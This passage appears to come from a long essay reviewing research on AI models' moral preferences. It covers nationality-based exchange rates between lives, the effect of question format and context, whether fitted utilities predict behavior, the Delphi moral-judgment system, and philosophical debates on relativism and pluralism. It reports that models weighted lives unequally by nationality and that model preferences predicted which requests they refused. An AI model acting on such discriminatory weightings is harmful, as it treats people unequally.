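| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives equal to one Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The order stayed the same, so the lean does not seem to come only from the wording. In the formula with equal slopes, the gap divided by the slope fell from 1.8 to 0.5 for Japan and the United States. It is unclear from the rates whether the gap shrank or the slope rose. The new wording gives every number twice, once for the people saved and once for the people who die, which may have made the answers depend more on the numbers.

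The study's first author replied that terminal illness exists everywhere, so a rescue from it reveals nothing special about a country. He also said the team had tried several phrasings and got very similar results. But he agreed that the questions ask a model to evaluate states of the world, not to choose between mutually exclusive actions. He argued that if the new wording describes different states, one should expect different utilities.

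This reply supports the measurement better than it supports the headline that a model would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. If the two wordings describe different situations, the original rate applies to only one of them, and not the one most people imagine when they read the headline. If the wordings describe the same situation, the rate depends on an irrelevant detail.

Mazeika and colleagues tested their method with prompts in seven languages, typing errors, different labels for the options and long passages of unrelated computer code. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions. But easy comparisons can raise a correlation, and models rank curing a sick child far above a gift of $10 in every version. The same problem can arise when researchers test chatbots against the World Values Survey.

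### A neutral answer

In the driverless-car surveys, many people who saved women when they had to choose preferred equal treatment when it was offered. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether GPT-4o would change its answers in a similar way. They had it compare every pair of the same 11 countries in both orders, three times each. One version used a four-point scale, which forced GPT-4o to lean towards one country. The other added a middle answer for no preference.

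GPT-4o again favored some countries when it had no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" every time that answer was available, so all 11 countries had the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that the unequal values may come from the design of the questions rather than a bias deep in the model. They averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, so their result does not give a corrected exchange rate.

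*Utility Engineering* has a reasonable answer to part of this objection because its method can detect indifference. When Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between a car and $3,000, it answered A whichever option came first. It chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into 50 percent for each outcome, which counts as equal utility. If GPT-4o had answered the questions about nationality in this way, the rates would have been close to 1. They were not, so GPT-4o must lean towards some countries when it has to choose.

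The two results are compatible, because a respondent can have a slight preference and still say that it should not count. But the neutral answer is weak evidence that a model weighs lives equally. Companies train chatbots to avoid discriminatory statements, and a scale with "no preference" in the middle makes the acceptable answer obvious.

### Other cultural measures that change with the question

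Khan and colleagues think the problem goes well beyond questions about lives. They used five models from 2024 and early 2025 to test three assumptions behind many studies of models' cultural values.

A model's answer can change when only the format of the question changes, contrary to one assumption behind such studies. The researchers asked 180 opinion questions, listing the answers in ascending or descending order and requesting either a number or the full text of an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey. A study could therefore place a model nearer to Japan or to Brazil depending on the order of the answer options.

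They found similar instability in a task closer to real work. The models rated 600 pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as how individualist or collectivist they were. Asking the models for reasons before they rated the letters significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions. Telling them they were hiring managers, job applicants or career coaches did too, although people in these roles should largely agree on what makes a good letter.

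A second assumption is that a model resembling a culture on one dimension will also resemble it on others. The researchers had the models answer a survey on behalf of 65 countries and grouped the countries by their answers. Groups based on one or two dimensions matched the groups based on all six hardly better than chance. The same was true of the human answers, so the result is a reason not to generalize from one dimension for either people or models, but it is little evidence about models in particular.

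The third assumption is that a model will answer like people in a given country if told to. On average, the gap between the models' answers and a country's human answers was 6.1 times the gap between two countries' human answers. Program-optimized prompts reduced the ratio to 1.9. Some of the gap is probably unavoidable, as it was when Wedgwood and colleagues compared single answers with survey results.

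Khan and colleagues think some of these evaluations have value. They recommend that researchers preregister their methods, as many psychologists do, and look for variations that would overturn a result. Either step would make it harder to publish only the question format with the most striking answer.

### Time to reason

In the original experiments, GPT-4o had to reply with one letter. In the discussion of the critic's results, the study's first author wrote that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. He compared the values measured without and with reasoning to people's quick and considered judgments. He gave no figures, but his claim deserves some trust because it goes against his own headline result.

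How much this matters depends on how people use the models. One participant in the discussion thought that any system trusted with life-and-death decisions would surely reason first. Another replied that such decisions are most likely to arise in war and medicine, where speed matters and a quick model may seem good enough. A rate measured without letting the model reason could be relevant to a system that sorts emergency calls in a fraction of a second, but much less relevant to one that writes a ten-page recommendation.

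### The same choice in an essay or a Reddit post

Users rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two options without context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put the choices into ordinary writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. They compared these with the bare question and let all five models reason briefly before choosing.

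They first had the models compare 15 countries on six traits, including how beautiful the people are and how democratic the country is. In 37 percent of the tests, two contexts gave significantly different results. For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, they also tried rewording the instructions, which made a significant difference in only 10 percent of tests, and changing the randomness of the answers, which did so in only 5 percent. All five models ranked poorer countries relatively higher in a video script and lower when asked the bare question. The bare question is therefore another context rather than a neutral way to find a model's true ranking.

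Trhlik and colleagues then fitted utilities to 50 outcomes, including preventing one death in each of seven world regions. Each model made 122,500 choices. The overall order was very stable between contexts (average correlation 0.96), but 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

Some models ranked outcomes about human life more consistently across contexts than others. The correlation between rankings in a model's two least similar contexts was 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 0.42 for the Chinese model Qwen3. Claude was less consistent when comparing outcomes on different subjects. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script and in none in the other three contexts.

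The researchers also report that exchange rates changed by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. This figure needs careful interpretation because their rate is a ratio of two utilities, with "no change" set to zero, rather than the ratio of lives from a log curve. It also compares the highest of five contexts with the lowest, so it reflects random error as well as real change. On average, two contexts differed by a smaller factor of 1.55.

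Log-curve rates could be even more sensitive, because they depend on an exponential. If a new context halved the gap between Japan and the United States but left the slope unchanged, the critic's original rate of 6.2 would fall to 2.5. A safety report that gives one rate for a model should therefore name the task used to measure it.

### Whether the utilities predict behavior

A model's preference between hypothetical outcomes may not affect what it does. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open questions, such as which painting someone would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time, which shows that the utilities do not depend on the A-or-B format. The critic objected that no painting was in danger and that a model can easily tell such a question from a real emergency.

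Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect the quality of their work. They fitted utilities for seven models over outcomes that included saving people of different nationalities and religions. The utilities predicted 94 percent of held-out choices, so the models' preferences were again consistent. The models then wrote essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told each model that if its text won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which ranked either high or low in that model's own preferences.

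Other language models judged the texts without knowing what the sponsor had promised. If the preferences worked as incentives, texts written for a preferred outcome should have won more often.

| What differed between the two texts | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
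| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The result for preferred outcomes is close to chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The other rows show that the models could write better and that the judges could tell the difference. Even with the promise of saving 1,000 lives, the models wrote no better than in a competition with no outcome attached.

Zhou and Ackerman infer that the fitted preferences are not desires that motivate the models, and that preferences that seem bad are not necessarily dangerous. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. The writing tasks did not ask the models to decide anything about the people whose lives were at stake, so they did not test whether the models' decisions would favor some groups over others. A loan officer may write equally careful letters to everyone and still reject more applicants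 from one group.

Research by Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman summarize, comes closer to that question. Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted which donations the models recommended and which requests they refused, although the effects on performance were mixed or absent. Recommending a donation involves choosing between recipients, much as in the original questions. So a preference that doesn't affect how well a model translates a text could still affect where it advises a donor to give.

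*Utility Engineering*'s first author also argued that stated preferences matter in themselves. If a person says that he hates people from some country, others will find this worrying even if he has not harmed anyone. The comparison is fair to a point, but people would worry less if he said it only when made to pick one of two countries and denied it whenever he could decline to choose.

### A test with a real decision

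A forced-choice rate measures how a model's answers to one kind of question vary with the group and the number of people. To find out whether a model treats people unequally, researchers have to give it a task it would do in practice and change only the people's nationality or race. To test the claim about ten American lives, for example, they could ask a model to advise a general on which troops to risk, compare charities in different countries, or set safety standards for a company's factories in those countries.

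The charity case is the easiest to test. A donor might ask which of two programs to support when both cost the same and have equally good evidence, but one would save 100 people in Japan and the other 500 in the United States. If the model treats one Japanese life as worth ten American lives, it should recommend the Japanese program. If it recommends the American one, it treats a Japanese life as worth fewer than five American lives in this task. The researcher can then lower the American number until the recommendation changes, and repeat the test with the countries reversed. The model should be free to reason and to call the programs equally good if it could do so with real donors.

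Many decisions involve one person at a time, so a test can't vary the number of people. A hospital could instead send the model the same 1,000 patient records twice, changing only the stated nationality, and count how often it recommends urgent treatment each time. If the model marks about half of the patients as urgent, a difference of five percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The hospital should also test different words for the same group, since "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" produced such different results.

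A model with equal exchange rates could still fail tests of this kind. For example, small and medium-sized models gave worse advice in Hindi and Swahili than in English, a difference that questions about whose life to save would not have revealed.

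## Whether a record of moral opinion can supply the right answer

A hospital that finds a language model recommending urgent care more often for patients of one nationality still has to decide whether the difference is wrong. A survey can show only what people think about that. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle went further than a survey by building Delphi, a program that learned from ordinary people's judgments to call actions right or wrong. Delphi, released in October 2021, answers "it's good" to "helping a friend" and "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news".

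### The people behind Delphi's judgments

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes the training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. It combines existing datasets, and about 87 percent of it comes from one, Social Chemistry. The situations in Social Chemistry come from two Reddit forums, a collection of short stories and the advice column Dear Abby. Paid workers wrote rules of thumb about them, for example that it is rude to run a blender at 5 a.m.

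Only 137 people took part in writing and labeling the 292,000 rules of thumb in Social Chemistry. Of these workers, 89 percent were White and 7 percent Black, and 94 percent had lived in the United States for at least ten years. The Delphi team increased the number of examples by turning statements into questions, changing verb forms, adding context and reversing rules to create false ones.

Judging by Desmet and colleagues' figures, leaving out other countries probably distorts most answers more than including too few Black Americans does. But race can matter a great deal on particular questions, as it did for the chatbot's reply about a lynching tree.

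### What the accuracy figure measures

Delphi scored 92.8 percent on examples it had not seen in training. The score is the average of two tests, in which crowdworkers judged 91.2 percent of its free-form answers and 94.3 percent of its yes-or-no answers plausible. It therefore measures agreement with crowdworkers, and nobody checked the answers against anything else.

Delphi also sorts actions into good, bad and up to the individual. Its answers matched the raters' labels 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 40.6 percent for a program that always gives the most common label. The match rises to 93.5 percent if "good" and "up to the individual" count as the same answer. The researchers reasonably combined them because it hardly matters whether eating apples is good or merely allowed. But people also disagree about whether something is a moral matter at all, and the combined score leaves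 out some of that disagreement.

Many of the judgments seem easy. A smaller version of the model was right 86.9 percent of the time after training on only 0.1 percent of the data, about 1,400 examples. One source dataset excludes divisive subjects, such as mercy killing and capital punishment, by design. High accuracy on such material is weak evidence of how a model would handle questions on which groups disagree.

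Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, report that GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, matched the raters only 79.5 percent of the time. They conclude that companies' usual training does not fully teach a model to predict moral judgments. Delphi was trained on judgments from the same sources as the test, so part of its lead over GPT-4 may come from familiarity with these raters' habits.

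### Failures across groups and cultures

Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that visitors to Delphi's public website easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements out of it, and that the site added a disclaimer within days. Small changes in a question could also reverse the answer. Delphi rated practicing the drums "okay" at noon and at 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30, and it rated genocide "wrong" but "okay" if it created jobs.

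Delphi's answers about other cultures were not consistently accurate. It rated greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, which Jiang and colleagues consider correct, but it also rated the greeting as acceptable in Qatar. It rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there regard it as unclean.

To test Delphi for bias, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, which gave about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every rejected statement as evidence of bias. Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of the statements overall. The rate was 6.1 percent for socioeconomic groups such as homeless people, 1.8 percent for people from particular countries, 0.6 percent for racial and ethnic groups, and zero for gender groups.

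Some of these failures may not be moral errors. "People from North Korea have the right to freedom of opinion" can be read as a claim about North Korean law, which would make "no" the accurate answer. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the failure rate fell from 1.3 percent to 0.2 percent. The remaining failures, about 15 statements, are harder to excuse. A later version also learned from 200,000 crowdworker answers to visitors' questions, many of them about identity, and this version roughly halved the original 1.3 percent rate.

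The researchers in this test did not use public opinion as the standard for what was right. They point out that the Declaration forbids slavery even though this excludes the views of people who support it. Anyone who scores a model of public opinion against a list of rights must already accept that public opinion can be wrong.

### From "people call it wrong" to "it is wrong"

A month after Delphi's launch, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) challenged its developers' description of it as a model of descriptive ethics. They argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that a program that answers "it's wrong" is making a moral judgment, not reporting one. In the revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that the World Values Survey also publishes people's moral views without endorsing them.

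The comparison only partly works, because the survey states who was asked and how many gave each answer, while Delphi's "it's rude" leaves out both. An answer such as "about 70 percent of these American raters would call this rude" would be descriptive and would also show that about 30 percent disagreed. The developers moved in this direction in 2025, when they described Delphi as a system that predicts the judgments of American participants, most of them educated and White, and said they did not necessarily endorse those judgments. They had already written that nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority.

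Averaging many moral opinions reduces individual errors but not shared ones. Jiang and colleagues mention that a believer in moral truth might think the average is close to it, since the average of many guesses about the marbles in a jar is often very good. Suppose a jar holds 500 marbles and individual guesses are typically off by 100 in either direction. The average of 1,000 guesses will be off by only about 3. But if the curved glass makes everyone guess 50 too high, the average will be about 550 however many people guess. Talat and colleagues give an example of a shared moral error: prejudice against Roma, which most people hold in some parts of Europe. Moral opinions also can't be checked by counting, as guesses about marbles can.

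Talat and colleagues further argue that conflicting judgments cannot produce a consistent set of rules. Jiang and colleagues call this a philosophical mistake, because moral philosophers routinely start from intuitions that contradict each other and revise them until they fit. They are right about philosophers, but a vote revises nothing. It can even create a contradiction that no voter believes:

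| | Killing is always wrong | Euthanasia is killing | Euthanasia is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second rater | Yes | No | No |
| Third rater | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but the majority's three answers are not. A program that learned them as separate facts would learn the contradiction too.

Delphi's developers took their method from John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in many people's considered judgments. Twenty years later he added that general principles of justice must also correct those judgments, so ethics has to "work from both ends". The developers agree, and say that Delphi supplies only the judgments. A count of opinions cannot provide the reason needed to reject the majority's view of the Roma.

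### Whether ethics can have a benchmark

A benchmark is a dataset combined with a way of scoring programs on it. LaCroix and Luccioni argued in 2025 that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. Scoring a decision as morally correct requires a correct answer, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one. Moral realists believe in moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. Error theorists hold that all moral claims are false because there are no such facts. Emotivists think that "murder is wrong" expresses a feeling and is neither true nor false.

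If a carmaker tested its software against the Moral Machine's data, the score would measure how closely the car's choices matched the average player's. LaCroix and Luccioni worry that the company would then advertise the car as more ethical than its rivals, and that buyers would trust it for that reason even though nobody had measured how ethical it was.

They consider the objection that a program can learn to recognize pictures of unicorns even though unicorns don't exist. They reply that the pictures are real and people agree on what a unicorn looks like, while data about moral opinions are data about conventions. But people agree on some moral questions about as much as they do about unicorns. Their reply therefore allows that on those questions a program could at least be tested against that agreement, whatever the agreement is called.

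LaCroix and Luccioni's argument also does not prove that a moral test is impossible. It shows that researchers should not assume moral facts exist, but a researcher with good arguments for such facts could base a test on them. They add that even if moral facts exist, no dataset can cover every rare situation a system will face. Driving tests and medical exams have the same limit, and people still learn something from them.

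Failing the most useful test of this kind is a good reason to reject a system, but passing it does not make the system ethical. For example, a realist and an emotivist can agree not to take advice from a program that approves of genocide when it creates jobs.

When a test mixes agreed and disputed questions, the difference between two programs' scores may come entirely from the disputed ones. Suppose nearly everyone accepts the same answers to 900 of 1,000 questions, and the other 100 divide people 55 to 45. Two programs answer all 900 as people expect. On the other 100, one always sides with the majority and the other always with the minority. If the majority's answer counts as correct, the first program scores 100 percent and the second 90 percent, even though 45 percent of people prefer the second program's answer on each disputed question.

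LaCroix and Luccioni would rather measure how well a system matches particular values and state whose they are. This would make the choice of values visible, though it would not settle whose values to use. Few people would take a score reported as "92.8 percent agreement with American crowdworkers" as proof that a system is moral.

### What public opinion can justify

Even a perfect record of people's values can't establish what is right. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim and colleagues (a different Kim from the one who modeled the Moral Machine's players) argue that preferences are facts, and that facts alone can't make a decision ethical. The argument that cars should save the young because most players saved the young has the same form as the plainly bad argument that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest.

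One could repair the argument by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the values people actually show. Kim and colleagues reject that premise because most people cheat a little, and whole societies have accepted slavery. A designer can keep bad behavior out of the training data, but then the machine's morals come from the designer's principles. Kim and colleagues mention a robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians to keep to the right. If it had learned on a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people.

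The paper does give public opinion a role, as a fact to which a principle applies. In some places drivers pull into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect this and make room. Elsewhere the same move causes accidents. A single principle, such as doing the most good overall, can therefore require different driving in different countries. The paper derives its principles from the idea that a reason valid for one person must be valid for anyone in the same position. It does not defend these principles in detail, and many philosophers would dispute them, so it is more convincing in showing that moral opinion falls short of the right answer than in explaining how to find that answer.

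Opinion can matter in two further ways without making a rule right. One is public acceptance, which the Moral Machine's researchers gave as their reason for consulting the public. If driverless cars are safer, a public refusal to use them would lead to more deaths. But prejudices can be popular too, so acceptance has to be weighed against other things.

The other is legitimacy, meaning the right to make a decision for others. The argument might go like this:

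1. Most of the people consulted want medical urgency to come first.
2. A public body that distributes donated organs should follow the public's considered view, unless this violates someone's rights.
3. Putting urgency first violates nobody's rights.
4. Therefore the public body should put urgency first.

This avoids the fallacy because the second premise is already a moral claim. The conclusion is about what the body should do, and the public could still be wrong about urgency, just as voters can elect a bad government that is nevertheless entitled to govern.

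Legitimacy depends on how the opinions were collected. The participants in the American kidney exercise knew that their answers would inform a policy, though most worked in transplant hospitals. The workers behind Delphi's data were paid to write rules of thumb about other people's anecdotes, and nobody asked them to set rules for anyone. Talat and colleagues call a system built on such data "populism without democracy", because it relies on majority opinion but gives people no chance to debate or contest the result. A survey average can carry some authority if those affected can challenge it and a named body is accountable for it.

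### Relativism and the argument from disagreement

Relativism would link opinion to rightness more directly, because it holds that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standard that some group or person accepts. If what is right for Danes is whatever Danes accept, a good survey of Danes would show what is right for them.

In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), the American philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that saying someone morally ought to do something presupposes an informal agreement that the person shares. He thought this explained why many people consider it worse to harm someone than to refuse help. Rich and poor alike gain from a rule against harm, but under a rule requiring help, the rich would give most of the help and get little in return, so they all settled on a strong duty not to harm and a weaker duty to help. He later argued that the absence of a single true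 morality best explains why moral views vary so much.

In *Natural Moralities* (2006), David Wong argues that moralities exist to help people cooperate and lead worthwhile lives, and that several can do this well. One may give priority to individual rights and another to duties within a community. But he holds that human nature and the purpose of morality rule some codes out, so a code is not adequate merely because a group accepts it.

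The argument from disagreement has gaps. People may disagree because some of them are misinformed or profit from a practice, as slaveholders did. They may also share a standard but differ about the facts, as when two villages both believe in honoring the dead but one burns bodies and the other buries them. Harman's argument depends on disagreements that would survive full information and honest reflection, which surveys do not test for.

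Even if there is no single true morality, it does not follow that each nation or ethnic group has its own. Error theorists would conclude that no moral claim is true. If disagreement does show that moral truth is relative, it is probably mostly relative to individuals, since most of the disagreement that Desmet and colleagues measured was within countries and ethnic groups.

The three versions of relativism permit different starting values. Under simple group relativism, the values must be group averages and must differ wherever the groups do. Under Harman's version, they depend on the agreements a particular person accepts, and a group average is only a first guess at those. Wong's version allows starting values to differ by group within limits, so a designer would have to check each average against those limits before using it.

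### Universalism and shared norms

Universalists hold that at least some moral standards apply to everyone. *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, published in 2019 by Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse, provides the best-known recent evidence that people share such standards. The paper examines anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgments of seven kinds of behavior: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting property. In 961 of 962 cases the judgment was favorable. The exception came from the Chuuk islands in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a show of dominance.

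Not every society's accounts mentioned all seven, and the accounts record what an anthropologist took to be the general view, so they probably miss dissent. Still, the result weakens the first premise of the argument from disagreement. Agreement among 60 societies does not prove universalism, because it is also a fact about opinion, and many societies once agreed that slavery was acceptable.

For a designer, the study's main limit is that it shows whether a behavior counts as morally good or bad, but not how much it counts. An official with one job to fill may have to choose between her cousin and a better-qualified stranger. The societies in the study might all approve of both helping relatives and dividing things fairly, yet disagree about whom she should hire. The countries in the Moral Machine survey also differed mainly in how strong their preferences were.

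Universalism would allow the same starting values for everyone, or one principle that leads to different rules where the facts differ, as with merging into traffic. It would not allow a person's life to count for less because people in the area think it should. A universalist still has to say which standards are universal and how much each one counts, and a designer who gets this wrong will impose the mistake on everyone.

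### Pluralism

Isaiah Berlin agreed with universalists that some values are genuine whatever a particular society thinks. But in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) and later essays, he argued that these values can conflict, as liberty can with equality or justice with mercy, and that no formula settles every conflict. A person or society may reasonably give up some of one good for another. This is the incommensurability that Raz illustrated with the lawyer and the clarinettist, applied to whole ways of life.

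Berlin did not consider himself a relativist. He thought people could understand how a human being might live by the values of a distant culture, even if they would not choose those values themselves. He also thought nearly all societies share some minimum of common values. A pluralist can therefore say that a society has gone wrong, for instance if it sees no reason to spare people pain.

This view supports a range of starting values rather than a single set. A pluralist might accept any lung allocation score that gives the risk of dying on the waiting list between 20 and 40 percent of the weight, and reject any score that ignores that risk. Within that range, weights could differ between countries, and just as easily between neighbors.

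But a transplant network needs one number, and pluralism leaves the choice of that number to a fair procedure. The legitimacy of the procedure therefore matters more to a pluralist than to a universalist, who believes the right number exists. Someone also has to decide which numbers are acceptable. A designer who can't decide between relativism, universalism and pluralism could assign a probability to each, as with moral theories, but would again need a common scale to compare them.

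### Dissenters and people with two groups

If 60 percent of people in a town want to keep Roma children out of the local school, simple group relativism implies that a teacher there who objects is mistaken by definition. She would become right if enough of her neighbors came to agree with her. Talat and colleagues point out that abolitionists and campaigners for gay rights also began as minorities. On this view, they were wrong until they had persuaded most people.

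Dissent is also common even when every question has a clear majority. Suppose 70 percent of a group hold the majority view on each of ten questions, and people's answers to different questions are unrelated. Only about 3 percent of members will agree with the majority on all ten, so a system that treats the majority view as right for every member would overrule about 97 percent of them on at least one question.

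A relativist can answer that a group's standard may differ from its current opinion. The townspeople may believe in fairness to children but fail to see that this includes Roma children. If so, the teacher is right by the town's own standard. This is a good defense of relativism, but it removes relativism's appeal for a designer, because a survey of the majority cannot establish what a standard requires if the majority can misunderstand it.

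Harman's version does not require the teacher to exclude the children, because she has not joined any agreement to do so. But it makes it hard for her to say that her neighbors ought to let the children in if the neighbors share no agreement that requires it. Wong could criticize the town for a practice that damages cooperation and ruins lives, but his criticism would rest on his limits on acceptable moralities, which do not depend on the town's opinion.

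The other difficulty is that a person can belong to more than one group, as the woman from São Paulo does. Suppose most people in one of her groups think that adult children must take an aging parent into their home, and most people in another think a good nursing home is just as acceptable. Group relativism then implies both that she has this duty and that she does not. If the standard of her country of residence applies, she could lose the duty by moving. If the larger group's standard applies, her duty depends on how a census office draws its categories. Neither group's standard contains a rule for choosing between the two.

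A chatbot that helps her plan her mother's care can avoid the problem by asking what she thinks she owes her mother, and what her mother wants. A pluralist would accept this because either arrangement can be part of a decent life, and a universalist could accept it if the choice is hers to make. Asking the townspeople about the school is different because they would be deciding what happens to someone else's children. The school could use their answers to judge how much resistance to expect, but not as a reason to turn the children away.
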